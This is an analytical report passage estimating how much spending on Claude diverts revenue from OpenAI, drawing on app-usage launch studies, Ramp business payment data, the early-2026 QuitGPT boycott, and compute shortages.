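In *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues studied consumers instead of developers. They tracked the phone apps of seven AI assistants worldwide from May 2023 to December 2025 and compared the 30 days before each of 15 launches with the 30 days after. Total daily users rose after every launch, by an average of 13.7%. App revenue also rose every time, by an average of 12%, although downloads rose after only half of the launches. ChatGPT gained users when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June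 2024, and Claude gained users when OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025. The researchers think competition between the labs is probably not zero-sum, but they acknowledge that their method can't show that the launches caused the growth.

The 13.7% growth after launches looks about three times as fast as normal, based on a rough estimate from the paper's own figures. Over the 31-month study period, according to the paper, ChatGPT went from 122 million daily users and 89% of the market to 392 million and about 79%. Dividing users by share puts the whole market at about 137 million users at the start and just under 500 million at the end, which is growth of about 4% a month.

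That starting date is almost certainly wrong, because OpenAI released its first ChatGPT phone app in May 2023, and the app can't plausibly have had 122 million daily users that month. The beginning of 2025 fits much better. Cohen and colleagues report that ChatGPT added an average of 1.2 million daily users per day in the first quarter of that year, which would account for about 108 million of the 270 million it gained in total. If the whole rise happened during 2025, the market grew by 11% or 12% a month, and growth of 13.7% after a launch is barely above normal.

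A single average is still a crude baseline. On the same figures, ChatGPT's users grew by around 24% a month in the first quarter of 2025 and by about 6% a month for the rest of the year. Monthly growth of 15% after a launch would therefore be below the trend in February but well above it in October. Judging launches in 2024 requires a baseline from that year, which the paper doesn't provide.

A better test would apply the same 30-day comparison to periods with no major launch. Launches added less than two percentage points if total users typically grew by 12% in those periods, but almost nine if they grew by 5%. It may be hard to find enough launch-free periods, since 15 separate 60-day windows would fill all but about 75 of the study's roughly 975 days. Some windows overlap, which leaves more time free, but much of it could fall in 2023, when the market was very different. Researchers would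 also need to follow users for several months after each launch, because some people who joined in the first 30 days might otherwise have joined in the next 30.

The o3 launch shows how overlapping events can mislead. The researchers highlight a 19.1% rise in total users from the 30 days before the launch to the 30 days after, but this comparison would have shown strong growth even if OpenAI had never released o3. ChatGPT's growth had peaked in late March 2025, several weeks before the launch, at 5 million extra daily users per day. Most of that surge came partway through the first 30 days, so it raised the average for the later period more than the average for the earlier one.

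Claude's small user base makes its launches even harder to interpret. In December 2025, its phone app had about 2.5 million daily users, compared with 392 million for ChatGPT's. If Claude had doubled its users overnight and every new user had left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.6% of its users. At its early 2025 growth rate, ChatGPT would have replaced them in roughly two days. ChatGPT's continued growth when Anthropic releases a model is therefore consistent with any diversion ratio from 0 to 1.

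Daily user counts also differ from revenue. A person who cancels a $20 ChatGPT subscription but keeps using the free app is still an active user. Someone who opens both apps on the same day presumably counts twice in the total, so the market can appear to grow without anyone new using AI. Cohen and colleagues estimate that over 90% of ChatGPT's users never pay. Their revenue figures are closer to what a buyer needs, but they leave out API sales and business contracts and lack the same baseline.

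In February 2026, many people moved from ChatGPT to Claude without a new model to explain it. OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon, and a movement called QuitGPT encouraged people to leave ChatGPT. Daniel McCarthy, one of the researchers behind the phone study, says in Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" right afterwards while Anthropic's rose sharply. He sees this as the expansion effect, because the controversy drew attention to AI assistants in general.

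These customers resemble the ones this report began with, since they chose between labs based on the companies' conduct. But a flat user count is a bad result for a company used to growing. At 6% a month, ChatGPT would have gained over 5 million daily users in a typical week, about twice Claude's total two months earlier. The controversy may have brought Claude many people who had never used an assistant, or it may mostly have turned away people who would have stayed with ChatGPT or joined it. ChatGPT's growth could also have been slowing for unrelated reasons. McCarthy's description is consistent with all three explanations.

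### Applying launch studies to a single purchase

A launch may bring new customers into the market because it gives them a new product to buy. For example, some developers may have started using AI because Gemini 2.0 Flash was the first model fast and cheap enough for what they wanted to do. Subscribing to Claude doesn't give anyone else a new product to try. Even if a launch doubled the size of the market, someone who buys an existing model might still be spending money that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

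The Claude launches also don't show what Anthropic's customers would have done if it had sold nothing. People who adopted Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have stayed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and apparently most of them would have, which explains why rivals saw no visible effect. Suppose 95 of every 100 would have kept the older Claude and the other five would have used GPT-4o. Then the launch takes only 5% of the new model's use from OpenAI. If Anthropic disappeared, the 95 might all go to OpenAI or all choose open-weight models, and the launch data would be the same in either case.

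An outage at one lab would come closer to answering the buyer's question, because it removes the lab's models without changing anything else on sale. Developers on OpenRouter can name backup models to use when their first choice fails, so the marketplace's records could show where Claude's work goes during an outage. But people whose work can wait will wait for a short outage to end, and a developer might choose a different backup for an hour than for a year.

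Studies of past sales also miss competition for first-time customers, because OpenAI's sales don't fall when someone who was about to start paying for ChatGPT chooses Claude instead. The number of users in the market more than tripled in about a year, so a large fraction of each lab's customers must be recent arrivals, and much of the competition between labs is probably over such newcomers.

The launch studies therefore suggest that a successful new model is unlikely to quickly draw many existing developers away from rival labs, but they are weaker evidence about diversion in general. An advocate who assumed that nearly every dollar spent on Claude comes out of an existing OpenAI bill should lower their estimate of *D*. The studies don't provide a new estimate, though, and they are little help to someone buying AI for the first time.

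## What customer records show about switching, adding and first purchases

Payment records can show whether a firm that starts paying Anthropic stops paying OpenAI, pays both, or is buying AI for the first time. The most detailed public figures for businesses come from Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for other firms. Its monthly Ramp AI Index gives the percentage of those firms that pay for AI, in total and by vendor.

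*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's chief economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that 56.8% of the firms paid for AI in October 2026, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. The two labs' figures add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of firms paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% of firms, or nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers, must have paid both labs.

### What the Ramp AI Index counts

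Ramp counts a firm as an AI buyer in any month when the firm pays any amount for an AI product or service. It identifies these payments from merchant names and from the line items on receipts and bills. The sample has grown from about 30,000 US firms when Ramp (2025) launched the index to more than 85,000 on Ramp's (2026) dashboard.

Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) describes these firms as more tech-forward than US businesses in general. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares Ramp's September figure of 55.9% with 19.8% in a US Census Bureau survey from the spring. That survey covers a representative sample, but it measures use in the previous two weeks, not payment. Ramp's index also misses some AI use, because employees may use free tools or personal accounts and many firms get Google's Gemini in an office software bundle. Because of the bundling, Ramp's *The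 AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) says its 4.5% figure for Google is probably too low.

When Ramp announced in May 2026 that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, an OpenAI spokesperson said of its large corporate deals that "these are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card", according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*. Ramp also records invoices, which make up most of its payment volume, but OpenAI still seems to have had a point. Ramp soon changed its method to capture more of what large firms spend. The monthly changes in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* imply that the new method puts OpenAI at 39.6% of firms in April instead of 32.3%, and Anthropic at 38.5% instead of 34.4%. On the revised count, OpenAI was still slightly ahead in the month for which Ramp first declared Anthropic the leader.

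Figures from before and after the change therefore don't belong in a single trend.

| Month | Method | Any AI vendor | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Old | 44.8% | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| January 2026 | Old | 46.8% | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| February 2026 | Old | 47.6% | 34.4% | 24.4% |
| March 2026 | Old | 50.4% | 35.2% | 30.6% |
| April 2026 | Old | 50.6% | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| August 2026 | New | 55.2% | 39.5% | 43.5% |
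| September 2026 | New | 55.9% | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| October 2026 | New | 56.8% | 40.6% | 44.8% |

OpenAI's fall in April may partly result from the old method. The St. Louis Federal Reserve now republishes Ramp's series, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes OpenAI as levelling off since late 2025 rather than falling.

### Who Anthropic's new customers were

Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic quadrupled its share of firms over the year to April 2026, while OpenAI grew by "only 0.3%". That figure is in percentage points, since the same post describes Anthropic's move from 30.6% to 34.4% as a rise of 3.8%. Anthropic gained about 26 points over the year, while OpenAI went from about 32.0% of firms to 32.3%. Overall adoption rose by 9 or 10 points from 41% in May 2025, a figure Wiggers (2025) reported at the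 time in *Corporate AI adoption may be leveling off, according to Ramp data*.

If no firm stopped paying for AI that year and the sample stayed the same, at most 10 of Anthropic's 26 points came from firms buying AI for the first time, and at least 16 came from firms that already paid some vendor. If all of those existing buyers had been OpenAI customers and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost 16 points and gained at most 10 from first-time buyers, so its share would have fallen by at least 6 points. Its share didn't fall, so under these assumptions many of the firms that took up Claude must have kept OpenAI or never had it.

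Both assumptions may be wrong. The sample grew from about 30,000 firms to 50,000, so at least 40% of the firms in the later sample weren't in the earlier one, and they may have been paying for Claude before they joined Ramp. Some firms also stopped paying for AI. If 5% of the sample did so, first-time AI buyers could account for up to 15 points of Anthropic's 26-point gain.

Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, which covers January 2026, looks at switching more directly. About 4% of each lab's business customers cancelled in a typical month. Ramp argues that OpenAI would have the higher cancellation rate if firms were leaving it for Anthropic, and so rules out switching.

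That conclusion is too strong, because equal cancellation rates show that OpenAI wasn't losing customers faster than Anthropic was, but not where either lab's former customers went. At a cancellation rate of 4% a month, OpenAI would lose customers equal to about 1.5% of all firms on Ramp every month. Anthropic gained 2.8 points in January, so those firms would account for about half of that gain if they all moved to Claude.

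Ramp's better evidence is that 79% of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI. Firms paying both labs made up about 16% of all firms. Ramp puts that share at 8% a year earlier, which is impossible if, as it reports in the same post, only 4% of firms were paying Anthropic then. One of the two figures must be wrong or refer to a different group of firms, so the claim that the overlap doubled is unreliable.

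By May, 52% of firms using either lab used both, according to Ramp's article on the new frontrunner. If that figure describes April, we can work out how customers were divided between the two labs.

| Share of all firms on Ramp | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid both labs | 16% | 23% |
| Paid only Anthropic | 4% | 12% |
| Paid only OpenAI | 20% | 9% |

Anthropic's share of firms rose by about 15 points in those three months. Roughly half of the gain was in firms paying both Anthropic and OpenAI, and half was in firms paying only Anthropic. Overall adoption rose by less than 4 points, so firms new to paying for AI can't easily account for all of the rise in Anthropic-only customers. Some of those customers had probably dropped OpenAI, whose share fell by 3.6 points. The old method missed some of OpenAI's customers, though, so the number that left may be smaller than this suggests.

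The same article says that 43% of Anthropic's customers had "switched from another GenAI vendor", but doesn't define "switched". They can't all have left OpenAI, because about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers were still paying OpenAI in the April figures. *The Great AI Switching* (2026), a set of charts made from Ramp's data, has a similar measure that is clearly defined. It counts customers "who were using another AI provider first", and they made up 34% of Anthropic's customers in February 2026. A firm that kept ChatGPT and added Claude would count. If Ramp used "switched" in the same sense, the 43% includes firms that kept their other vendor as well as firms that cancelled it, so it can't be used to estimate diversion.

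### Firms buying AI for the first time

Spending by first-time buyers shifted from OpenAI to Anthropic in just over three months. In early December 2025, OpenAI received 60% of the money that new buyers spent with the two labs. By mid-March 2026, Anthropic was receiving over 73% of all spending by first-time buyers, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* (2026), which counts firms instead of dollars, found a similar share, with Anthropic winning about 70% of new buyers who chose between the two.

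Overall AI adoption sped up slightly when Anthropic began growing quickly, as expected if Claude was drawing in firms that wouldn't otherwise have paid for AI. Adoption rose by about 0.7 percentage points a month between May and November 2025, when it stood at 45%, according to Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025). From then until April it rose by about 1.1 points a month, which added about 2 points more than the earlier pace would have. Anthropic gained about 19 points over the same five months. So even if Claude caused the whole acceleration, only about one in eight of its new customers was a firm it had brought into the market.

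First-time buyers are harder to classify. According to *The Great AI Switching*, OpenAI won 77% of them just before September 2025 and Anthropic won 21%. By February, OpenAI's share was 32% and Anthropic's was 65%. Suppose 100 firms a month were buying AI for the first time in the earlier period and 165 in the later one, in line with the faster rise in overall adoption. OpenAI's new customers then fell from 77 a month to 53, while Anthropic's rose from 21 to 107. If Claude's popularity caused the acceleration, OpenAI lost 24 firms a month and Anthropic gained 86, a ratio of about 0.3. If 165 firms would have bought AI anyway and divided as they did before, OpenAI would have won 127 of them and Anthropic 35. Compared with those figures, OpenAI lost 74 firms a month and Anthropic gained 72, a ratio close to 1.

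Both cases look identical in OpenAI's cancellation figures, so anyone who relies only on cancellations and overlap will tend to underestimate diversion.

Firms new to AI may have become a larger part of Anthropic's growth since April. On the new method, Anthropic's share of firms rose by about 6 points between April and October, and overall adoption rose by about the same amount, so every net addition could in principle have been a firm new to AI. OpenAI gained about 1 point.

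### Why counts of firms are a poor guide to dollars

A firm with one $20 subscription and a firm that spends $2 million a month on tokens each count once in the adoption figures. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms on Ramp. Among 1,000 such firms, the top 10 would supply an average of 8% of revenue each and the other 990 about 0.02% each, so one top firm would bring in about as much as 400 of the others. If a top firm moved half its work from Claude to OpenAI, both labs would still count it as a customer, but the lost revenue would cancel out about 200 ordinary firms switching completely in the opposite direction.

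Kharazian says the firms in the top group are similar, mostly technology, finance and technical-services companies with venture capital funding. In October, the 1% of AI buyers that spent most per employee had a median bill of $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 for the median AI buyer. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Most of the money therefore depends on a few hundred software-heavy firms rather than on the typical firm on Ramp.

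Those firms generally use several vendors and can move work between them without opening or closing an account. If one started spending $5,000 a month on Claude and cut its monthly OpenAI bill by $4,000, its diversion ratio would be 0.8, but Ramp's overlap figures would show only that it had added a second vendor. To measure the ratio properly, a researcher would need to compare how OpenAI bills changed at firms that took up Claude and at similar firms that didn't.

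Ramp tracks token spending at firms that use its software to manage those costs, though it warns that they are not a representative sample. In the week ending 23 October, Anthropic received 60.5% of their token spending, up from 51.3% four weeks earlier, while OpenAI's share fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Total spending rose 8.9%, so spending on Anthropic rose by about 28% and spending on OpenAI fell by about 14%. For October as a whole, however, Kharazian's figures show token spending up 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. The percentage of firms paying each lab barely changed. The weekly swings are too large and too temporary to serve as an estimate of diversion from OpenAI to Anthropic, and a few big customers could have caused them.

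### The slowdown of autumn 2026

Total AI spending grew 1.65% in October 2026, which was very slow for this market. Average monthly token spending on Ramp had grown thirteenfold between January 2025 and the spring of 2026, or roughly 20% a month.

Spending by the biggest spenders did not collapse during the slowdown, although early figures suggested it had. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the top 1% of firms had cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, and quoted Kharazian calling this a "crack in the AI thesis". The figure came from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), which reported a fall from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August but cautioned that many engineers take holidays in August and that the data were still incomplete. Ramp's dashboard now puts August at $8,568, above the July figure in that report. Unless Ramp has raised July by a similar amount,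 the reported drop was mostly due to incomplete data.

Now that growth has slowed to 1% or 2% a month, it no longer hides a lab's losses as it did around the model launches, so one lab's gains are more likely to show up as a fall at another. Diversion is therefore easier to see but not necessarily larger.

Whether it is larger depends on why spending has slowed. Firms may have reached the limits of their AI budgets. According to Ramp, Uber's chief technology officer said early in the year that the company had already used up its AI budget for 2026. If a firm can't spend more on AI in total, an extra dollar for Claude has to come from another AI vendor, and the ratio is high unless that vendor sells open-weight models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (2026) also argued that, with fewer new firms left to sign up, the labs' growth would have to come increasingly from existing customers, which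 are the ones with OpenAI spending they could cut.

Falling prices are the other main explanation. The average price per million tokens fell 21% in the month before Kharazian's November update, and firms have been making cheaper models the default for their staff. On the dashboard, token use rose 37% over four weeks while spending rose 8.9%. A firm paying less per token may be spending less than it budgeted. If it then buys more from Anthropic, that money could easily be new to the industry, even though the market has hardly grown.

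There is little sign that firms are abandoning the frontier labs for open-weight models. In June 2026, 5.8% of AI-buying firms paid for platforms that offer such models, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Of those firms, 93.2% also paid Anthropic and 85.8% OpenAI. Ramp concludes that the cheaper models aren't replacing either lab, but a firm can keep its account and send it less work, which also limits what the overlap between the labs can show. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is a more visible threat. Its share of firms rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October while overall adoption rose by 1 point, so more than half of its gain probably came from firms already paying for AI. A buyer who considers only OpenAI when estimating diversion will increasingly underestimate it.

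### The move from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026

Business records don't show why a firm chose Claude. The events of late February 2026 are closer to the case of a buyer who chooses a lab for ethical reasons. Anthropic refused a partnership with the Pentagon, and on 28 February OpenAI announced one. The QuitGPT campaign encouraged a boycott of ChatGPT. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) linked the boycott to OpenAI's $200 million contract.

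*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher on 28 February than the day before. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on 27 February and 51% on 28 February. On 2 March, they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 28% and then 25%, or 60% in two days, so some of the new users were paying.

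The 295% rise in uninstalls sounds dramatic partly because few people delete an app on a normal day. If one ChatGPT user in 1,000 usually did, the rise would bring that to about four in 1,000. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell 13% on the Saturday of the announcement, but many people use such apps less at weekends, and Sunday's number was only 2% below the previous week's. ChatGPT also had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude, so most of Claude's growth could have come from people leaving ChatGPT without a visible drop in ChatGPT's numbers.

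### The campaign's numbers

Some accounts of the boycott make much larger claims. TheTechGenAI's *QuitGPT* (2026) says that over 1.5 million people cancelled ChatGPT subscriptions in March, but it cites no measurement from OpenAI or a payments company. It also says that Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily users that month, which was far from true in the US according to the app data below. The campaign's own Instagram account gained only about 10,000 followers after the news, by its operator's count, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026), from a newsletter sympathetic to the boycott, suggests that most of the people leaving were free users, though plenty had been paying.

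Even if the claim were true, OpenAI would have lost about 1.4% of its revenue. The 1.5 million subscriptions, at $20 a month, come to $360 million a year, and Axios reported that OpenAI was then on pace for about $25 billion a year.

It's also unclear how much of Claude's growth had to do with the Pentagon. The steepest rise in new paying subscribers ran from late January through February, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026), so much of it came before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic had also launched new products and run a successful advertising campaign. The app-tracking firm Similarweb, cited in Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026), cautioned against attributing the downloads to politics alone.

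There is even less reason to credit the boycott for changes among business customers. OpenAI announced its deal on the last day of February, so any protest by businesses should have appeared in March. That month, OpenAI's share of firms rose by 0.8 points and Anthropic's rose by 6.2. Ramp linked Anthropic's popularity in February to the backlash, and OpenAI's share fell by a then-record 1.5 points that month, but nearly all of that month came before the announcement.

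### How much was replacement

Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) gives March figures for the seven largest chatbot apps in the US. Claude's share of daily users rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March, while ChatGPT's fell from 42% to 38.7% and the whole market grew by 5%. For every 100 daily users in the market in February, Claude gained about 6.6, ChatGPT lost 1.4 and xAI's Grok lost 1.1. On a simple comparison, rivals' losses were less than 40% of Claude's gain.

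However, the market had been growing by about 3% a month since September. If it would have grown by 3% in March without Claude's surge, then the surge added only 2 users to the total, and rival apps would otherwise have gained the other 4.6, about 70% of Claude's new users. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 3%, and it double-counts anyone who opens two apps in a day. The diverted growth would not all have come from OpenAI, and the boycott would not have caused all of it. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) for the previous month shows that ChatGPT had already lost daily users for four months in a row, mostly while Gemini was gaining them. Apptopia credits Claude's rise largely to a better product and advertising.

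Daily use is also only loosely connected to revenue. BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising* reports that most of Claude's new subscribers chose the $20 plan, so someone who cancelled a $20 ChatGPT plan for it had a diversion ratio of 1. Heavier users may pay more for Claude than they did for ChatGPT. Using US card data, Frommer (2026) reports in *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* that the average paying Claude customer spent $63 in March and the average paying ChatGPT customer $22. If someone switched completely from the average ChatGPT bill to the average Claude bill, OpenAI would lose only 35 cents for every dollar Anthropic gained.

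### Whether it lasted

ChatGPT's uninstalls were still 132% higher in April than a year earlier, down from a 413% increase in March, according to AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Uninstall Rate Up 132% Year Over Year as Competition Bites* (2026), which takes the figures from press reports and Sensor Tower. ChatGPT's apps nevertheless passed 1 billion monthly users worldwide in May, according to The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds* (2026).

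Claude kept its new users, at least for a few months. In three surveys of US adults that Epoch AI (2026) and the polling company Ipsos ran in March and April, 3.0%, then 4.4%, then 4.3% said they had used Claude in the past week. In card records from about 28 million US consumers, the number of paying Claude customers rose about 75% between January and June and kept growing after a spike in March, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026).

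The best evidence on cancellations comes from YipitData, which analyses receipts in people's email. Its *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* (2026) followed 43,296 US ChatGPT subscribers from the end of December 2025 to the end of June 2026. Only 2,439 of them (5.6%) also paid for Claude at the start, so consumers were far less likely than firms to pay for both. Six months later, about two-thirds of those 2,439 still paid for both, 24.7% paid only for Claude, 5.0% only for ChatGPT, and about 3% for neither.

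Of the people who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, 27.5% dropped ChatGPT. These cancellations can't all be counted as diversion, because 19.6% of the people who paid only for ChatGPT dropped it too. If the two groups were otherwise alike, Claude accounts for the difference of about 8 percentage points, or less than a third of the cancellations in the group with both. But people who pay for two AI services are probably keener on AI than average and might otherwise have kept ChatGPT longer, in which case Claude's effect was larger. YipitData assumes that some subscriptions continue for up to 400 days unless it sees a cancellation, so it may have missed people who left.

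These people chose Claude two months before the Pentagon dispute, so they may differ from those who joined because of it. But they show how a second subscription can enlarge the market at first and later take sales from a rival. If someone paid $20 to each lab in December and dropped ChatGPT in April because Claude was good enough, all their spending on Claude was new money for the industry until April and was diverted from ChatGPT after that.

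## How limited capacity and price changes alter the effect

A diversion ratio describes only the buyer's own spending. If $12 of someone's $20 Claude subscription is new money for frontier labs, their total revenue grows by $12 as long as nobody else's price or service changes. But labs often run short of chips, and then some of one customer's extra use displaces other customers' use.

### Why added demand may not become added use

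Economists usually work this out from two numbers. The *elasticity of supply*, *a*, is the percentage by which sellers increase the quantity they offer when the price rises by 1%. The *elasticity of demand*, *b*, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases after the same rise. (Economists often write it as a negative number; *b* is its size.)

Suppose buyers suddenly want 1% more AI at the current price. The price rises by some percentage *p* until supply matches demand again. Buyers then want 1 − *bp* percent more than before and sellers offer *ap* percent more, so *p* = 1 ÷ (*a* + *b*), and the quantity sold rises by

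*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

percent. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1.1, that comes to 0.5 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.31. Less than a third of the added demand becomes added use, because the higher price leads other customers to use less.

The effect on revenue is different because everyone now pays the higher price. The table shows the effect of a 1% rise in demand when *b* is 1.1.

| Elasticity of supply | Rise in use | Rise in price | Rise in revenue |
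|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no extra capacity at any price) | 0% | 0.91% | 0.91% |
| 0.5 | 0.31% | 0.63% | 0.94% |
| 2 | 0.65% | 0.32% | 0.97% |
| 10 | 0.90% | 0.09% | 0.99% |

In the second row, $12 of new demand adds only $3.75 of use, measured at the old prices, but the labs collect $11.25 more. If buyers were less sensitive to price, with *b* at 0.5, the labs would collect $18 more instead. A shortage of chips can therefore limit how much AI people use without limiting how much money the labs receive, and this kind of buyer is worried about the money.

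### How sensitive buyers are to price

The figure of 1.1 comes from Demirer and colleagues, who compared companies that host the same open-weight model on OpenRouter at different prices. Their simplest estimate was 0.55, but it compared models of different quality. Comparing hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also adjusts for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, is 1.11. At that elasticity, a host that raises its price by 10% loses about 10% of its tokens.

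The elasticity for the whole market should be substantially smaller than this estimate, as the researchers point out, because it counts only people who use less AI altogether. In these data, a developer who leaves one host to run the same model on another counts as a lost sale, even though total AI use hasn't changed. OpenRouter's software also picks a host for many customers, partly on price, so some of the measured sensitivity reflects the software's choices rather than the customers'. The estimates also leave out Claude and GPT models, because different hosts charge almost identical prices for them.

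Buyers may respond more strongly to price changes over several years, since firms take time to decide what to use AI for. Some buyers are probably also more sensitive to price than others. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) assumes, without measuring it, that independent developers respond strongly to prices and that companies with AI built into their software respond much less.

The supply elasticity of 0.5 is only an illustration, but there is good reason to expect a low figure in the short run. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) notes that the available hardware sets a hard limit on production and that nobody can store or resell tokens, so a lab can't produce them overnight to sell during the morning peak.

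### When a lab limits use instead of raising its price

The formula assumes that the price rises until demand fits capacity, but frontier labs rarely change the price of a model already on sale. In Demirer and colleagues' data, closed models' prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations, weighted by use, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. A lab that keeps its price and runs out of chips has to ration them, for example by lowering usage limits, and some existing customers may then leave.

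Suppose that for each dollar a new customer spends, the careful lab loses *x* dollars from existing customers, and a fraction *R* of that money goes to rivals. For each new dollar, the careful lab then gains a net 1 − *x* dollars, and rivals lose *D* − *xR* dollars instead of *D*.

For example, someone who would not otherwise have paid for AI buys a $20 Claude plan. Their use crowds out $20 of other customers' spending on Claude, and $12 of that moves to OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue stays the same, while OpenAI, the company the buyer wanted to avoid, gains $12. If the new customer had switched from a $20 ChatGPT plan, OpenAI would have lost $20 and regained $12.

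When a lab is full, the effect of a purchase depends on how likely the newcomer would otherwise have been to pay a rival, compared with the people they displace. If both are equally likely, the purchase changes who gets to use Claude but not what any lab earns. Heavy users tend to hit limits first, and many of them need AI for work, so *R* could easily be higher than the *D* of a newcomer who could do without AI.

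A subscription can also displace more revenue than it brings in. Simon Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, calculated that on a $100-a-month plan he had used Claude tokens worth about $1,200 at API prices in 30 days. If Anthropic would otherwise have sold that capacity to API customers, it lost about $12 in API sales for every $1 he paid. Someone who asks a few questions late at night probably doesn't displace any other customer's use.

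However, Anthropic may serve a new customer with capacity taken from research rather than from existing customers. It runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The article estimates that at most 27% of computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. If the capacity comes from research, *x* is 0, and the purchase slightly delays research now while helping to pay for more of it later. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it chooses between taking capacity from research and taking it from customers, so outsiders can't calculate *x*.

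### Anthropic's limits and OpenAI's offers in spring 2026

Anthropic's capacity shortage began when its coding tool, Claude Code, became a hit in 2025. The company limited free use and raised some prices, according to The Indian Express article *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Amodei said that revenue and usage grew 80-fold on an annualized basis in the first quarter of 2026, while Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth (VentureBeat, 2026).

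In March, Anthropic made subscribers use up their five-hour allowances faster on weekday mornings, US Pacific time. It expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before, according to the notice quoted in Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude’s Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits*. For those users the change worked like a price rise, because they paid the same fee for less use when they wanted it.

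Outages drove some business customers away. The Claude API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. That is about 23 hours of downtime, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% availability that established cloud companies usually maintain. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, said he preferred Anthropic's model but had moved to OpenAI because Claude kept going down. If extra demand caused those outages, purchases from Anthropic sent revenue to OpenAI in this case.

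OpenAI also courted Anthropic's unhappy customers. In May, Anthropic began metering the use of outside agent tools separately, and some users replied online that they were switching to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two free months of Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*. Customers who accepted paid nothing for Codex at first, so the effect on OpenAI's revenue depended on how many later paid for it.

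Angry posts and one named company don't show how much business moved. In April, despite the outages, Anthropic's share of firms on Ramp rose and OpenAI's fell, so fewer firms left Anthropic because of the shortage than joined it. These shares don't reflect firms that moved only part of their work.

OpenAI was also short of computing capacity, which limited how many customers it could take from Anthropic. It was closing its video app, Sora, partly to free computing power for coding and business products, and its finance chief said the company was shelving projects for lack of capacity. When both labs are at capacity, a customer whom Anthropic turns away may displace another customer at OpenAI, or may use Google or an open-weight model instead.

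Prices also rose that spring, mostly through new models and contracts. OpenAI charged twice as much for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, and Willison estimates that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6 for the same work. By April, large companies using either lab's coding tools were paying full API prices. Scarcity would explain these increases, but so would better models. The rental price of Nvidia's latest chips is clearer evidence of scarcity, since it rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months.

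The shortage eased unusually fast in May, when SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use a whole data centre built for xAI. The deal provided more than 300 megawatts within the month. Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits, stopped reducing them at peak hours, and raised the API limit for its lowest tier from 30,000 input tokens a minute to 500,000, according to ITPro's *Anthropic is increasing Claude Code usage limits*.

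### Whether Anthropic was still short in late 2026

Anthropic was still short of computing capacity in the autumn. In its October prospectus, it said it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". The same month, dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported that the company was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In mid-November, Amodei told investors that computing was Anthropic's "deepest business dilemma" (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*).

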